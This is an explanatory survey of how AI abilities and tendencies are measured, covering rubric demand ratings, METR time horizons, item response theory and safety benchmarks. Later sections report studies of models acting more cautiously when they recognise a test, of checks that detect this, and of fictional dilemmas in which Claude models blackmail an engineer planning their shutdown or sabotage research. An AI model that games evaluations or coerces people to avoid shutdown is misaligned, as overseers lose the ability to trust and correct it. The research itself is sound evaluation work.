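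### Predicting single answers

A model's ability profile and a question's demand ratings can be used together to predict whether the model will answer correctly. In the earlier toy example, the model has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and the question has demands (0, 4, 1, 0). Subtracting each demand from the matching ability gives margins of +1, −2, +3 and +2. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. Raising that ability from 2 to 4 would bring its margin to zero and give the model roughly an even chance, while raising the third from 4 to 6 wouldn't help. The margins add up to +4, so a formula that let strengths make up for weaknesses could wrongly predict success.

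For serious prediction, Zhou and colleagues prefer an assessor, a separate predictor that estimates whether a given model will succeed on a given question. They trained one for each model on that model's past results. Each assessor is a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, and it takes a question's 19 ratings as input. They compared this approach with a random forest that used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of the question's words) and with a version of Llama-3.1-8B they fine-tuned to predict success from the question's full text.

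The first figure in each cell below is the chance that the assessor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. The figure in brackets is the calibration error, the typical gap between the predicted probability and the actual success rate. Both figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

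| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) |
| Embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model separated successes from failures as well as the ratings did, though its probabilities were less accurate. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, compared with 4 seconds on a laptop chip for the ratings. The ratings had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers held out whole benchmarks from training, the ratings scored 0.75 with a calibration error of 0.04, while the other two assessors got much worse.

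Predictions for reasoning models worsened the most on new benchmarks, by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the other models. The researchers attribute this to the battery, which has too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models and doesn't cover some combinations of demands. Prediction was least reliable for the newest kind of model on unfamiliar tests, where an overseer would most want to use it.

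These results support the ratings more directly than the ability profiles, because the random forest is not given the 18 ability estimates. It learns from scratch how each model responds to each combination of demands. The results also don't show that there are 18 separate abilities, since the researchers got comparable predictions from 11 broader dimensions, and even from the six most useful ones.

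In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) used the ratings to predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from a few of its questions. They had GPT-4o rate every question on 16 of the scales, grouped questions with similar ratings, and tested the model on one question from each group. With 0.25% of the questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, their predictions were off by 3.2 percentage points on average. With 2% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, they were off by 2.9 points.

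Bean and colleagues compared their method with an IRT-based one that needed the results of 319 earlier models before it could choose any questions. The ratings have the advantage of describing questions instead of models, so they need no earlier results and work on a brand-new benchmark. But a whole-benchmark score is easier to predict than a single answer because many of the errors cancel out. Bean and colleagues also used the same rater and prompts as the original study, so their success doesn't show that a different rater would do as well.

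### A middle way: tagging questions with skills

Educational testers have long used cognitive diagnosis models, which combine expert judgment about questions with statistics from the answers. Experts first list the skills that each question needs. In a common version called DINA, a test taker either has a skill or lacks it:

P(success) = 1 − s with all the required skills, and g without them

Here s is the chance of a careless slip and g is the chance of a lucky guess. Suppose a question requires the test taker to read a table and add fractions, with s = 0.1 and g = 0.2. Someone with both skills answers correctly 90% of the time, while someone with only one skill or neither answers correctly 20% of the time.

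The experts' tags give each skill a meaning that doesn't depend on who takes the test. But the slip and guess rates are usually estimated from many test takers' answers, so they still depend partly on who was tested. Recording each skill only as present or absent also loses detail. For example, a model that adds 5-digit numbers perfectly but fails at 90 digits doesn't clearly fit either category.

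The linear logistic test model keeps difficulty graded. It replaces the difficulty b in the IRT formula with a weighted sum of the question's features, such as the number of steps or the rarity of the words. Once evaluators know the weights, they can calculate the difficulty of a question that nobody has answered. Zhou and colleagues name this model as a particular inspiration.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

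METR's scale has a single dimension, the time a skilled person needs for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

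P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter IRT formula with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, but the difficulty comes from how long people take instead of from other models' answers. The slope β also varies by model, whereas discrimination in IRT varies by item. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a 2-hour task, 50% on an 8-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task.

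METR fits h and β separately for each model. In March 2026 it was using about 230 tasks that take people between one second and more than 20 hours, and each model usually attempted each task eight times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new evaluations of public models in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this update added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

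A horizon doesn't depend on other models, but it depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR found that excluding the handful of tasks it had made public reduced this by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of them involve.

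The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Of the alternatives METR tried, a curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on unseen tasks. But a shared slope has to be estimated from all the models together, so each model's horizon depends slightly on which others were tested, which the method otherwise avoids.

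The times people take to complete tasks are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When no person had completed a task, a researcher estimated its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An overseer can therefore trust METR's trend more than its time horizon for any particular model.

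Even an accurate horizon applies only to tasks like those in the test. Newsroom America reports that some parts of the November study required judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had improved, though, to what METR calls "borderline above the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, OpenAI has found that its own models do less well on real work from its employees than on the easier tasks in METR's original set.

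Researchers can estimate horizons in other fields, but often from less data. When only a model's overall benchmark score is available, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) assumes that the slope equals the average from METR's own tasks. It warns that this can produce large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length.

Zhou and colleagues instead base their volume rating on human time, and they class that rating as extraneous to ability. A task may take a person ten hours because it needs rare expertise, or because it consists of 200 easy steps with a chance of a slip at each. METR's scale gives both tasks the same difficulty, so an overseer can't tell from a horizon alone whether a model lacks knowledge or makes too many small mistakes.

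### Are the steps on these scales equal?

Zhou and colleagues say the abilities they measure lie on a ratio scale, which would mean that a model at level 4 has twice as much of an ability as a model at level 2. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that anyone can measure AI capability this way. It accepts that a higher benchmark score is evidence of a better model, but argues that a small gain in score could reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse, so scores can't show whether progress is speeding up.

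The essay's argument also applies to rubrics. A rubric puts levels in order, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Hours have equal units and a true zero, but they measure time rather than ability, so a model may need more or less improvement to go from 1-hour tasks to 2-hour tasks than to go from 16-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks.

This objection does not undermine prediction. If somebody relabelled levels 1 to 5 as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the success rate at each level would be the same, and an assessor built from decision trees would make essentially the same predictions because it uses only the order of the levels. An overseer can reasonably claim that a model will probably fail at level 5, but would need much more support to claim that one model has twice the reasoning ability of another.

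### Do human categories fit AI models?

The rubrics are based partly on research on people and animals, and a language model's abilities may not fall into the same categories. Zhou and colleagues partly accept this, and left out some human categories, such as working memory and processing speed, that they say are not very informative about AI. They chose the rest so that people could understand the resulting profiles, and they offer the accuracy of the predictions as evidence that the categories also suit the models.

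Their comparison with the fine-tuned Llama supports the human categories more strongly than they claim. That assessor had the full text of each question and could learn any pattern that predicted failure, including patterns no psychologist would think of. On familiar tasks, it separated successes from failures no better than the 19 human categories did. If important non-human patterns were common in these benchmarks, it would probably have found some of them and predicted failure better.

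Ratings based on what a task demands of a person could still miss rare patterns. For example, neither 147 + 242 nor 147 + 252 involves carrying, so a person would find them equally easy, and they should get the same ratings on every rubric. But the middle column adds up to 8 in the first sum and 9 in the second. A model that looks only one column ahead, as Baeumel and colleagues found in small transformers, can determine the first digit of 389 but cannot reliably determine the first digit of 399. The ratings would not predict that difference.

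METR's method makes an even stronger assumption, that the longer a task takes people, the harder it is for models. METR mentions a more complex analysis in which a task's difficulty for models could differ from the time it takes people, but had not explored it thoroughly by March 2026.

### When the rater is also a model

GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the 15 models tested, so its ratings could have reflected its own weaknesses and predicted its failures unusually well. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models for the assessor that used these ratings, but also for the two assessors that didn't. This suggests that its failures were more regular than those of the other models.

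GPT-4o's agreement with human raters is reassuring, but it shows only that GPT-4o understood the rubrics in much the same way as five people did. Zhou and colleagues say that there is no ground truth for the levels and that people are not a gold standard. GPT-4o also got 29% of the questions wrong. It may have misjudged what some of those required, and the hardest questions matter most for measuring the strongest models.

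A more practical worry is that the scale could shift when the rater changes. The existing ratings are fixed, so anyone can reuse them to test new models. But the battery will need new, harder questions, and a newer model may rate them more strictly or more leniently than GPT-4o did. Level 4 would then mean different things for old and new questions. Evaluators could check for this shift by having the new rater re-rate some of the old questions, much as they use shared questions to link two IRT scales.

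### Is a prediction from demands a causal explanation?

Zhou and colleagues say that their method can explain failures causally. In the toy example, this would mean that the weak second ability causes the model to fail. But they did not look inside any model, and their data come from existing questions, where higher demands on one ability tend to come with higher demands on others.

The question selection doesn't fully separate the demands. On the natural science curve, the level 2 questions have no other demand above 2, but the level 4 questions can have other demands as high as 4. A model's success rate might therefore drop from level 2 to level 4 because the questions need more logic, even if the model knows enough science.

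An evaluator can test a causal claim without examining the model's internals, by changing the questions. Suppose a model fails chemistry problems that require it to recall a boiling point and then do a calculation. The evaluator could state the boiling point in each question, which lowers the demand for knowledge but leaves the calculation unchanged. If the model then solves most of the problems, the demand for knowledge was causing the failures. Pairs of questions that differ in only one demand would support the causal reading much more strongly than the 16,108 existing questions do.

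Such an experiment would not show why the model couldn't supply the boiling point. The network may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it and failed to retrieve it in this context. Both cases produce the same low rating for knowledge. The difference matters to an overseer who wants to know whether a model lacks a dangerous piece of knowledge, because a different prompt may bring out a fact the model has stored but not one it never learned.

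## Can a model's tendencies be measured as well as its abilities?

The curves in the last two sections only rise. That suits abilities but not tendencies such as risk aversion, where either too much or too little can cause failure.

Suppose a test has ten questions that reckless models fail and ten that overcautious models fail. A very reckless model and a very cautious one would each get 10 of the 20 right. The Rasch model uses only the number of correct answers, so it gives both models the same estimate. An evaluator could avoid this by reversing the curve for one set of questions. But that wouldn't help with the earlier choice between a certain $10 and gambles on $30 or $500, because a model can fail that question by being either too reckless or too cautious.

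### A curve that rises and then falls

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues solve this by multiplying two logistic curves, one rising and one falling. Each question has a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and a model should pass if its propensity θ lies between them:

P(success) = A · σ(a′(θ − b₁)) · σ(a′(b₂ − θ))

The first σ is small when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second is small when it has too much. On a scale where positive numbers mean risk aversion, the $10, $30 or $500 question has limits of −3 and 1, so a model fails it by being either extremely reckless or only slightly too cautious.

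A and a′ correct for narrow intervals. Without them, a model at 0.5 would have only a 39% chance of success on a question with limits of 0 and 1 and a slope of 1, even though it is exactly in the middle. That is too low, because a narrow interval should mean that a small bias is enough to cause failure, not that an unbiased model fails. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a red pot holding $100 and a blue pot holding $101. Even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, whereas if the blue pot held $200, only a strong preference would. A model with no preference should get both questions right.

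Dividing by the height of the peak would fix the middle but spoil the edges. In the same example, the chance of success at 0 and at 1 would rise to 94%, so the limits would no longer mark the points where success and failure are about equally likely. The researchers therefore also make the slope steeper when the interval is narrow. If r is half the width of the interval,

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, and A = 1/σ(a′r)²

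Success is now certain in the middle of every interval, and with a = 1 its probability at the edges is always between 50% and 57%. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second σ becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary two-parameter curve. An ability is therefore the special case in which having more of it never lowers the chance of success.

For a question with limits of −2 and 4 and a = 1, r is 3, a′ is about 1.40 and A is about 1.03.

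| Propensity (θ) | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| −4 | 6% |
| −3 | 20% |
| −2 | 52% |
| −1 | 83% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 52% |
| 5 | 20% |

A single failure on this question doesn't show whether the model's propensity is below −2 or above 4. If the model passes another question with limits of −3 and 0, its propensity is probably between −3 and −2. Maximum likelihood combines many such results into one estimate, and it needs no results from other models because the limits come from a written rubric.

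GPT-4.1 sets the limits by starting at level 0 and working outwards to −3 and +3, judging at each level whether a model with that much bias would still pick the unbiased option more than half the time. In one question, a researcher can choose $500 for certain, $400 for certain, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The gamble pays about $387 on average, so the certain $500 is best. GPT-4.1 gave this question limits of −1 and +3 because even a very risk-averse model should choose the $500, but a strongly risk-seeking one probably would not.

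### Measuring models that were told how to behave

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried the method on twelve models, from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-4o and o1. They measured risk aversion, introversion, ultracrepidarianism (the tendency to give opinions on matters one knows too little about), and an artificial propensity, a preference for red things over blue ones. They kept the questions easy so that few failures would come from a lack of ability. Each model answered them under seven system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation), graded from extreme bias in one direction to extreme bias in the other. Each model also answered with no system prompt, which gave its default level.

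The default levels differed a good deal. Llama 3.2 was strongly risk-seeking, at −2.79, while its larger relative Llama 3.3 was mildly risk-averse, at 0.78. Steerability, defined as the correlation between the requested and measured levels, was 0.9 or higher for most combinations of model and propensity. Introversion was the exception, with only 4 of the 12 models reaching 0.9. Nvidia's Nemotron had a steerability of 0.12 on introversion, compared with 0.99 on risk aversion.

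The estimates were least reliable for the default levels, which are usually what an overseer wants to know. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a simple baseline, GPT-4o's answers scored 0.83 with a prompt for extreme risk aversion but −0.03 with no prompt. Its estimated default level of −1.34 is therefore almost no help in predicting which questions it fails. This may be partly because a model without a strong bias passes most of these easy questions, leaving only scattered mistakes to explain. Extreme prompts could also produce unreliable estimates. When told to be as reluctant as possible to answer, o1 received an estimate of −13.68, far off the end of the scale, with a standard error of 393.

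The researchers then tested whether propensities help to predict which questions a model will get right. They trained assessors on Zhou and colleagues' 18 demand ratings, with and without added propensity ratings, and compared them by AUROC, which measures how often an assessor ranks a success above a failure (0.5 for guessing). The test used six existing benchmarks, including questions from law-school and civil-service exams. On benchmarks the assessor had not trained on, the propensity ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 on average. The gain appeared for 10 of 12 models and was statistically significant (p = 0.0068). On benchmarks the assessor had trained on, the gain was 0.0015, which was not statistically significant.

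A gain of 0.019 means that, out of every 1,000 pairs of one success and one failure, an assessor ranks about 19 more correctly. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings beat word embeddings by 0.07 on new tasks. The law-school exam gives a model few chances to be reckless or shy, but the gain was no larger on a set of questions chosen to reward restraint, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text. There, adding ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC by 0.016 to 0.019. The assessors received only ratings of the questions, not the models' measured levels, so these results are not direct evidence that the levels predict anything.

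Prompted propensities are an easy case for the scale. The prompt for strong risk aversion tells the model to take the safe option unless the risky one is worth more than twice as much or the safe one guarantees a significant loss. This closely matches the wording of the rubric, so any model that follows instructions will give answers that fit. The experiment does not show whether the scale can detect an unprompted tendency that came from training and appears only in some situations. It also used single multiple-choice questions, and the researchers expect propensities to matter more when models carry out long tasks or interact with people.

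The 28-propensity battery that Romero and colleagues released in October 2026 has many more questions but does not yet fill this gap, because they have not used it to measure any AI system. GPT-4o wrote its 8,376 questions, each with an intended interval, and GPT-5.1 then rated them without access to those intervals. GPT-5.1's interval matched the intended one exactly for 30.5% of questions and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%. One level is a sizeable error on this scale, where −1 is a mild bias and −2 a strong one. Exact agreement was lowest, at 8% to 9%, for the questions meant to separate a neutral model from a mildly biased one, and many real models may be near that boundary. Even perfect agreement would show only that two language models had applied the rubric in the same way. Each question also tests for too much bias in only one direction, so the battery makes little use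 of the curve's second side.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Safety benchmarks already test tendencies, although they don't come with intervals. Each counts a certain response, such as a refusal, as a pass. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted the ordinary two-parameter curve to eight of these benchmarks, using 192 models and 5,255 questions. They fitted each benchmark separately, then used the 134 models with complete results to look for factors, meaning shared dimensions that would explain why some benchmarks rank models alike.

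Three factors explained 77% of the variation between models, compared with 69% for two factors and 47% for one. The researchers named each factor after the benchmarks that belonged to it.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the answers are scored |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | By a language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | By a text-similarity measure or a classifier |
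| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | By searching for fixed phrases |

Refusal strictness behaves like a propensity. Models score well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by refusing harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on the first two tended to do badly on the third, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Each benchmark penalises mistakes in only one direction, so a rising curve can fit each one. A developer could therefore raise a model's HarmBench score by making it refuse more requests of every kind.

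A plain average of these three benchmarks combines scores that partly cancel. When the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging, a test of 25 well-chosen questions reproduced the full ranking of models with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. The resulting average is a good measure of how strict a model is, but how strict it should be depends on how one weighs harmful answers against needless refusals.

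The other two factors are less certain. The factors exactly match the scoring methods in the table, so they may partly reflect differences between those methods as well as between models. One way to check would be to score AdvBench's answers with a language model. The statistical criteria also differ on whether there are two factors or three. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only "at least two" as a firm conclusion, which is enough to rule out a single safety score. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, so an overseer cannot infer from a model's refusal of harmful requests whether it repeats common falsehoods.

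### Shorter tests and a limited pool

IRT also greatly reduced the number of questions needed. Three fixed tests of 25 questions, less than 2% of the total, estimated the three factors for models not used to choose the questions. These tests were clearly more accurate than random selections of the same size for refusal strictness and truthfulness, but barely more accurate for contextual harm. For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten questions chosen adaptively gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. The advantage shrank as tests got longer, and with 50 questions, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

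Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, reached a similar result with six benchmarks, two of which test knowledge or judgement through multiple-choice questions. Adaptive tests reproduced the full rankings with a correlation above 0.90 and at least 80% fewer questions on every benchmark where that correlation was attainable.

They also argue that IRT can separate models whose safety scores are all close to 100%. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 hostile prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, yet their estimated levels ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The gap between 95.7% and 99.9% is real, since it means about 43 failures compared with one. But differences among the very best models depend on a handful of answers, so an overseer shouldn't read much into them without harder questions.

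A short test works only if the estimated difficulty and discrimination of its questions are right for the model being tested. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in a post also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, say that their estimates apply to their own pool of models and that future models will need a new calibration. Their paper shows that estimates can depend heavily on the pool. They split the models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating AdvBench questions using one half, and measured the same questions on the other. The questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Adding prior assumptions that discourage extreme values raised this to 68%. An auditor who reuses the published numbers on a new kind of model therefore assumes that the questions work the same way on it.

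### Detecting altered or inconsistent answers

A model that recognises a safety test might behave more cautiously than usual. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this with a system prompt telling models that they were being evaluated and should take maximum care. In some runs the extra caution applied to every question, in others only to the model's weakest category of harm, and in others only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers then looked for signs of the extra caution in the answers to 196 HarmBench questions.

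The first check was person-fit, which flags answers that are improbable for a model at its estimated level. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, it caught 90% of the runs with caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of those with caution throughout. A uniformly cautious model looks like a stricter model, so few of its answers are improbable for its estimated level. There were only about 30 runs of each kind, so these rates are approximate.

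The researchers closed most of that gap by estimating each model's level again from 40 questions and comparing the result with an earlier estimate. This check caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs, and the two checks together caught between 94% and 97% of the runs of each kind. The comparison requires an accurate earlier estimate, because it would show no change in a model that had behaved on every test more cautiously than it otherwise would.

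False alarms also matter when few models misbehave. Suppose 2 of 100 models are selectively cautious. Person-fit would probably flag both, along with about 10 of the 98 ordinary ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to re-examine a model, and at this error rate it can't justify more than that.

Finally, they compared a model's individual answers with a stored record of its earlier ones. This can reveal that a company has replaced the model behind its public interface, even if the new model has the same overall level. Using 500 questions for each of 16 listed models, the researchers identified 13 of 14 distinct ones. They also found two listings that appeared to be the same model under different names. One model's answers to 33.6% of the TruthfulQA questions differed from those it had given two months earlier, while repeated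 runs would normally differ on about 2%, so the company had evidently changed something. An overseer can do all of this with black-box access, but none of these checks shows that a model behaves the same outside tests. The models in these experiments were also following an instruction, and one trained to evade the checks would be harder to catch.

### Is there a single tendency to refuse?

These checks give each model one refusal level on HarmBench. The October 2026 audit *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* tested whether one level is enough. It examined HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that averages five datasets into a single score. Four of them could plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of those four, the average model passed 92% to 94% of the questions, which left too little variation to analyse. Only HarmBench, where 81 models averaged 67%, could be studied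 question by question.

A single dimension did not describe the HarmBench answers well. The auditors hid a fifth of the answers, predicted them from the rest and measured the error by log-loss, which is lower for better predictions. The best statistical model with one dimension scored 0.322, while one with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text scored 0.258. The copyright questions were the most clearly distinct. The auditors suggest this is because whether an AI model reproduces a song lyric depends mostly on whether it memorised the lyric in training, and much less on any tendency to refuse.

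Without the copyright questions, two dimensions still predicted better than one, but by less (0.278 against 0.293). A single refusal level therefore summarises the remaining questions tolerably well, but it is misleading for the whole benchmark because a model could look safer than another on HarmBench just by having memorised less text.

The audit also tested whether questions work the same way for models from different developers. It matched OpenAI and Anthropic models that had similar overall refusal levels, then looked for questions that one group still passed more often. It found 13 among the 398 questions, but only one of these remained when it matched models separately on each of the three types of question. A comparison of open-weight and closed models found none, even though the closed models had a much higher average score (0.776 against 0.507).

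This suggests that most of the apparent differences between the two developers came from mixing several tendencies into one score, but it doesn't show that the questions work identically for both. With only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic ones, the test could easily miss moderate differences. Matching models on one type of question can also hide a real difference between developers, because the auditors used the same questions to do the matching.

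### Do models behave as they say they will?

Asking a model about its tendencies would take much less work than testing them. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models' self-reports with their behavior in four tasks. The tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy (here, how far a model gives way to the opinions of others), a model's honesty about its own confidence, and implicit bias (stereotyped associations between words).

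The researchers used two kinds of questionnaire. One measured the Big Five, the broad personality traits (such as extraversion and agreeableness) that most studies of language models' personalities use. The other, based on the theory of planned behavior, asked about a specific action, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in this game. They ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and questionnaire versions and calculated how closely its answers correlated with its behavior.

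The Big Five predicted almost nothing. Of 88 correlations, three were statistically significant, and two of those ran opposite to the theory's prediction. The specific questions were much better predictors when the model answered them in the same conversation as the task. Their average correlation was 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, similar to results for people. For implicit bias the correlation was −0.59, so models tended to give more stereotyped answers under the settings in which they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. The correlations also varied widely between models, even within a family. The average over all the tasks was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

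Part of this agreement came from the questionnaire itself. A model that has just rated a statement about playing carefully tends to play carefully afterward, even though nobody told it to be consistent. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the link disappeared for most models, though it remained for implicit bias and partly for honesty. The separate-conversation result is the one that matters to an overseer, because users' conversations almost never include a safety questionnaire.

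The difference between tasks seems to depend on how stable the behavior is. Under the same settings, implicit bias was nearly identical across conversations, honesty was partly repeatable, and sycophancy was not repeatable at all. No questionnaire could predict a tendency like sycophancy in this task, because it had no steady level. The two-sided curve has the same problem, since it gives each model a single θ for all situations.

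Kocielnik and colleagues found that giving models a detailed persona made their self-descriptions more distinct and more consistent between conversations, but their behavior remained unconnected to what they said. A company that customises an assistant's personality could therefore get a stable and convincing self-description that does not predict what the assistant will do.

### Does a trained tendency carry over to new situations?

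Developers try to train models to have steady tendencies, and their results show how far a tendency can extend beyond the situations it was trained in. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this using fictional dilemmas. In each, a model working as an agent has a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down, sabotaging a rival's research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average.

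Even before any new training, the rate of misbehavior depended on details that should not matter. In a version of the sabotage dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude. The researchers suggest that safety training had shaped how the model acts as Claude, and that under another name it fell back on what it had learned from fiction about AIs. An evaluator who tested only one name would have missed this difference.

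Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which it behaved well reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more such examples. But training on dilemmas so close to the test did not improve results as much in a separate automated audit, which covered a broader range of misconduct. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without removing much of it.

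Training on data less similar to the test worked better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, but takes no action and faces no dilemma itself. These conversations reduced misconduct on the test as much as the near-copies did, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and produced the best overall result on the automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, the misconduct rate was 19%.

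In another set of experiments, training on documents about those principles and on stories about AIs that behave well lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. These results are good reasons to think a trained tendency can be broad. But they come from one company's small and mid-sized models, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

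Anthropic's released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had blackmail rates at or near zero, but only Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas similar to the test. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. An overseer who knew only the blackmail results would have given the two models the same profile. To tell them apart, the overseer would have needed tests unlike the training examples, which requires knowing something about those examples.

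## Does the same profile mean the same thing for models of different families?

Two models can have nearly the same blackmail rate and still behave differently in other situations, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did. Ability scores can also mislead. Every model that takes a test gets a score, but the scores are comparable only if the questions work the same way for all the models.

### Measurement invariance

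Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. For every question and every level of ability θ, it requires that

P(success | θ, group) = P(success | θ)

The left side is the chance of success for a test taker with ability θ from a particular group, such as a model family. Invariance means that, for a given θ, this chance does not depend on the group. One family can still be much stronger than another, as long as models of equal ability have the same chance on each question.

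A question that breaks this rule shows differential item functioning (DIF). *Position* argues that nobody can assume invariance on a benchmark like MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, because developers fine-tune their models to different degrees on different data. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman et al., 2026) adds that models also differ in architecture and training procedure, so they vary far more than human examinees do.

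Rubric-based scales don't avoid the problem. Zhou and colleagues give each question the same demand levels for every model, but a level 4 question could still be easier for one model family than for another of equal ability. Their accurate predictions on new benchmarks don't rule this out, because they trained a separate assessor for each model.

### When one family has seen some of the questions

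Suppose model families A and B both have a true ability of 0 and take a test of 20 questions, each with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. Five of the questions were in B's training data, which makes them three units easier for B.

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the 15 other questions | 50% | 50% |
| Success on the 5 leaked questions | 50% | 95% |
| Success on the whole test | 50% | 61% |
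| Estimated ability (θ) | 0 | 0.46 |

B appears more able than A. Its θ of 0.46 predicts a score of 61% on fresh questions of the same difficulty, but it will actually score 50%.

To find the leaked questions, an evaluator can use the Mantel-Haenszel test, which sorts models into bands of similar estimated ability and compares the two families' odds of passing each question within each band. If 8 of 10 models from B and 5 of 10 from A pass a question in one band, the odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, a ratio of 4. The test then combines the ratios from all the bands. With hundreds of questions, some ratios will be large by chance, so the HarmBench audit *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* set its cutoff by simulating 5,000 sets of answers without any differential item functioning (DIF).

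The leak also distorts the matching. A model from A with a true ability of 0.46 passes each question 61% of the time. Compared with that model, B does too well on the leaked questions and too badly on the other 15, which would then seem biased against B. Evaluators deal with this by purification, in which they set aside the most suspicious questions, estimate ability again from the rest (the anchors), and repeat. With the 15 clean questions as anchors, both families get a θ of 0 and only the leaked questions seem biased.

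This fails if B has seen all 20 questions. B's estimated ability is then 3, and no question stands out, because IRT cannot distinguish every question being three units easier for B from B being three units more able. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with translated benchmarks. DIF tests need groups matched on ability, but a test's language affects a model's performance on the whole test, so it is unclear what a fair match would be.

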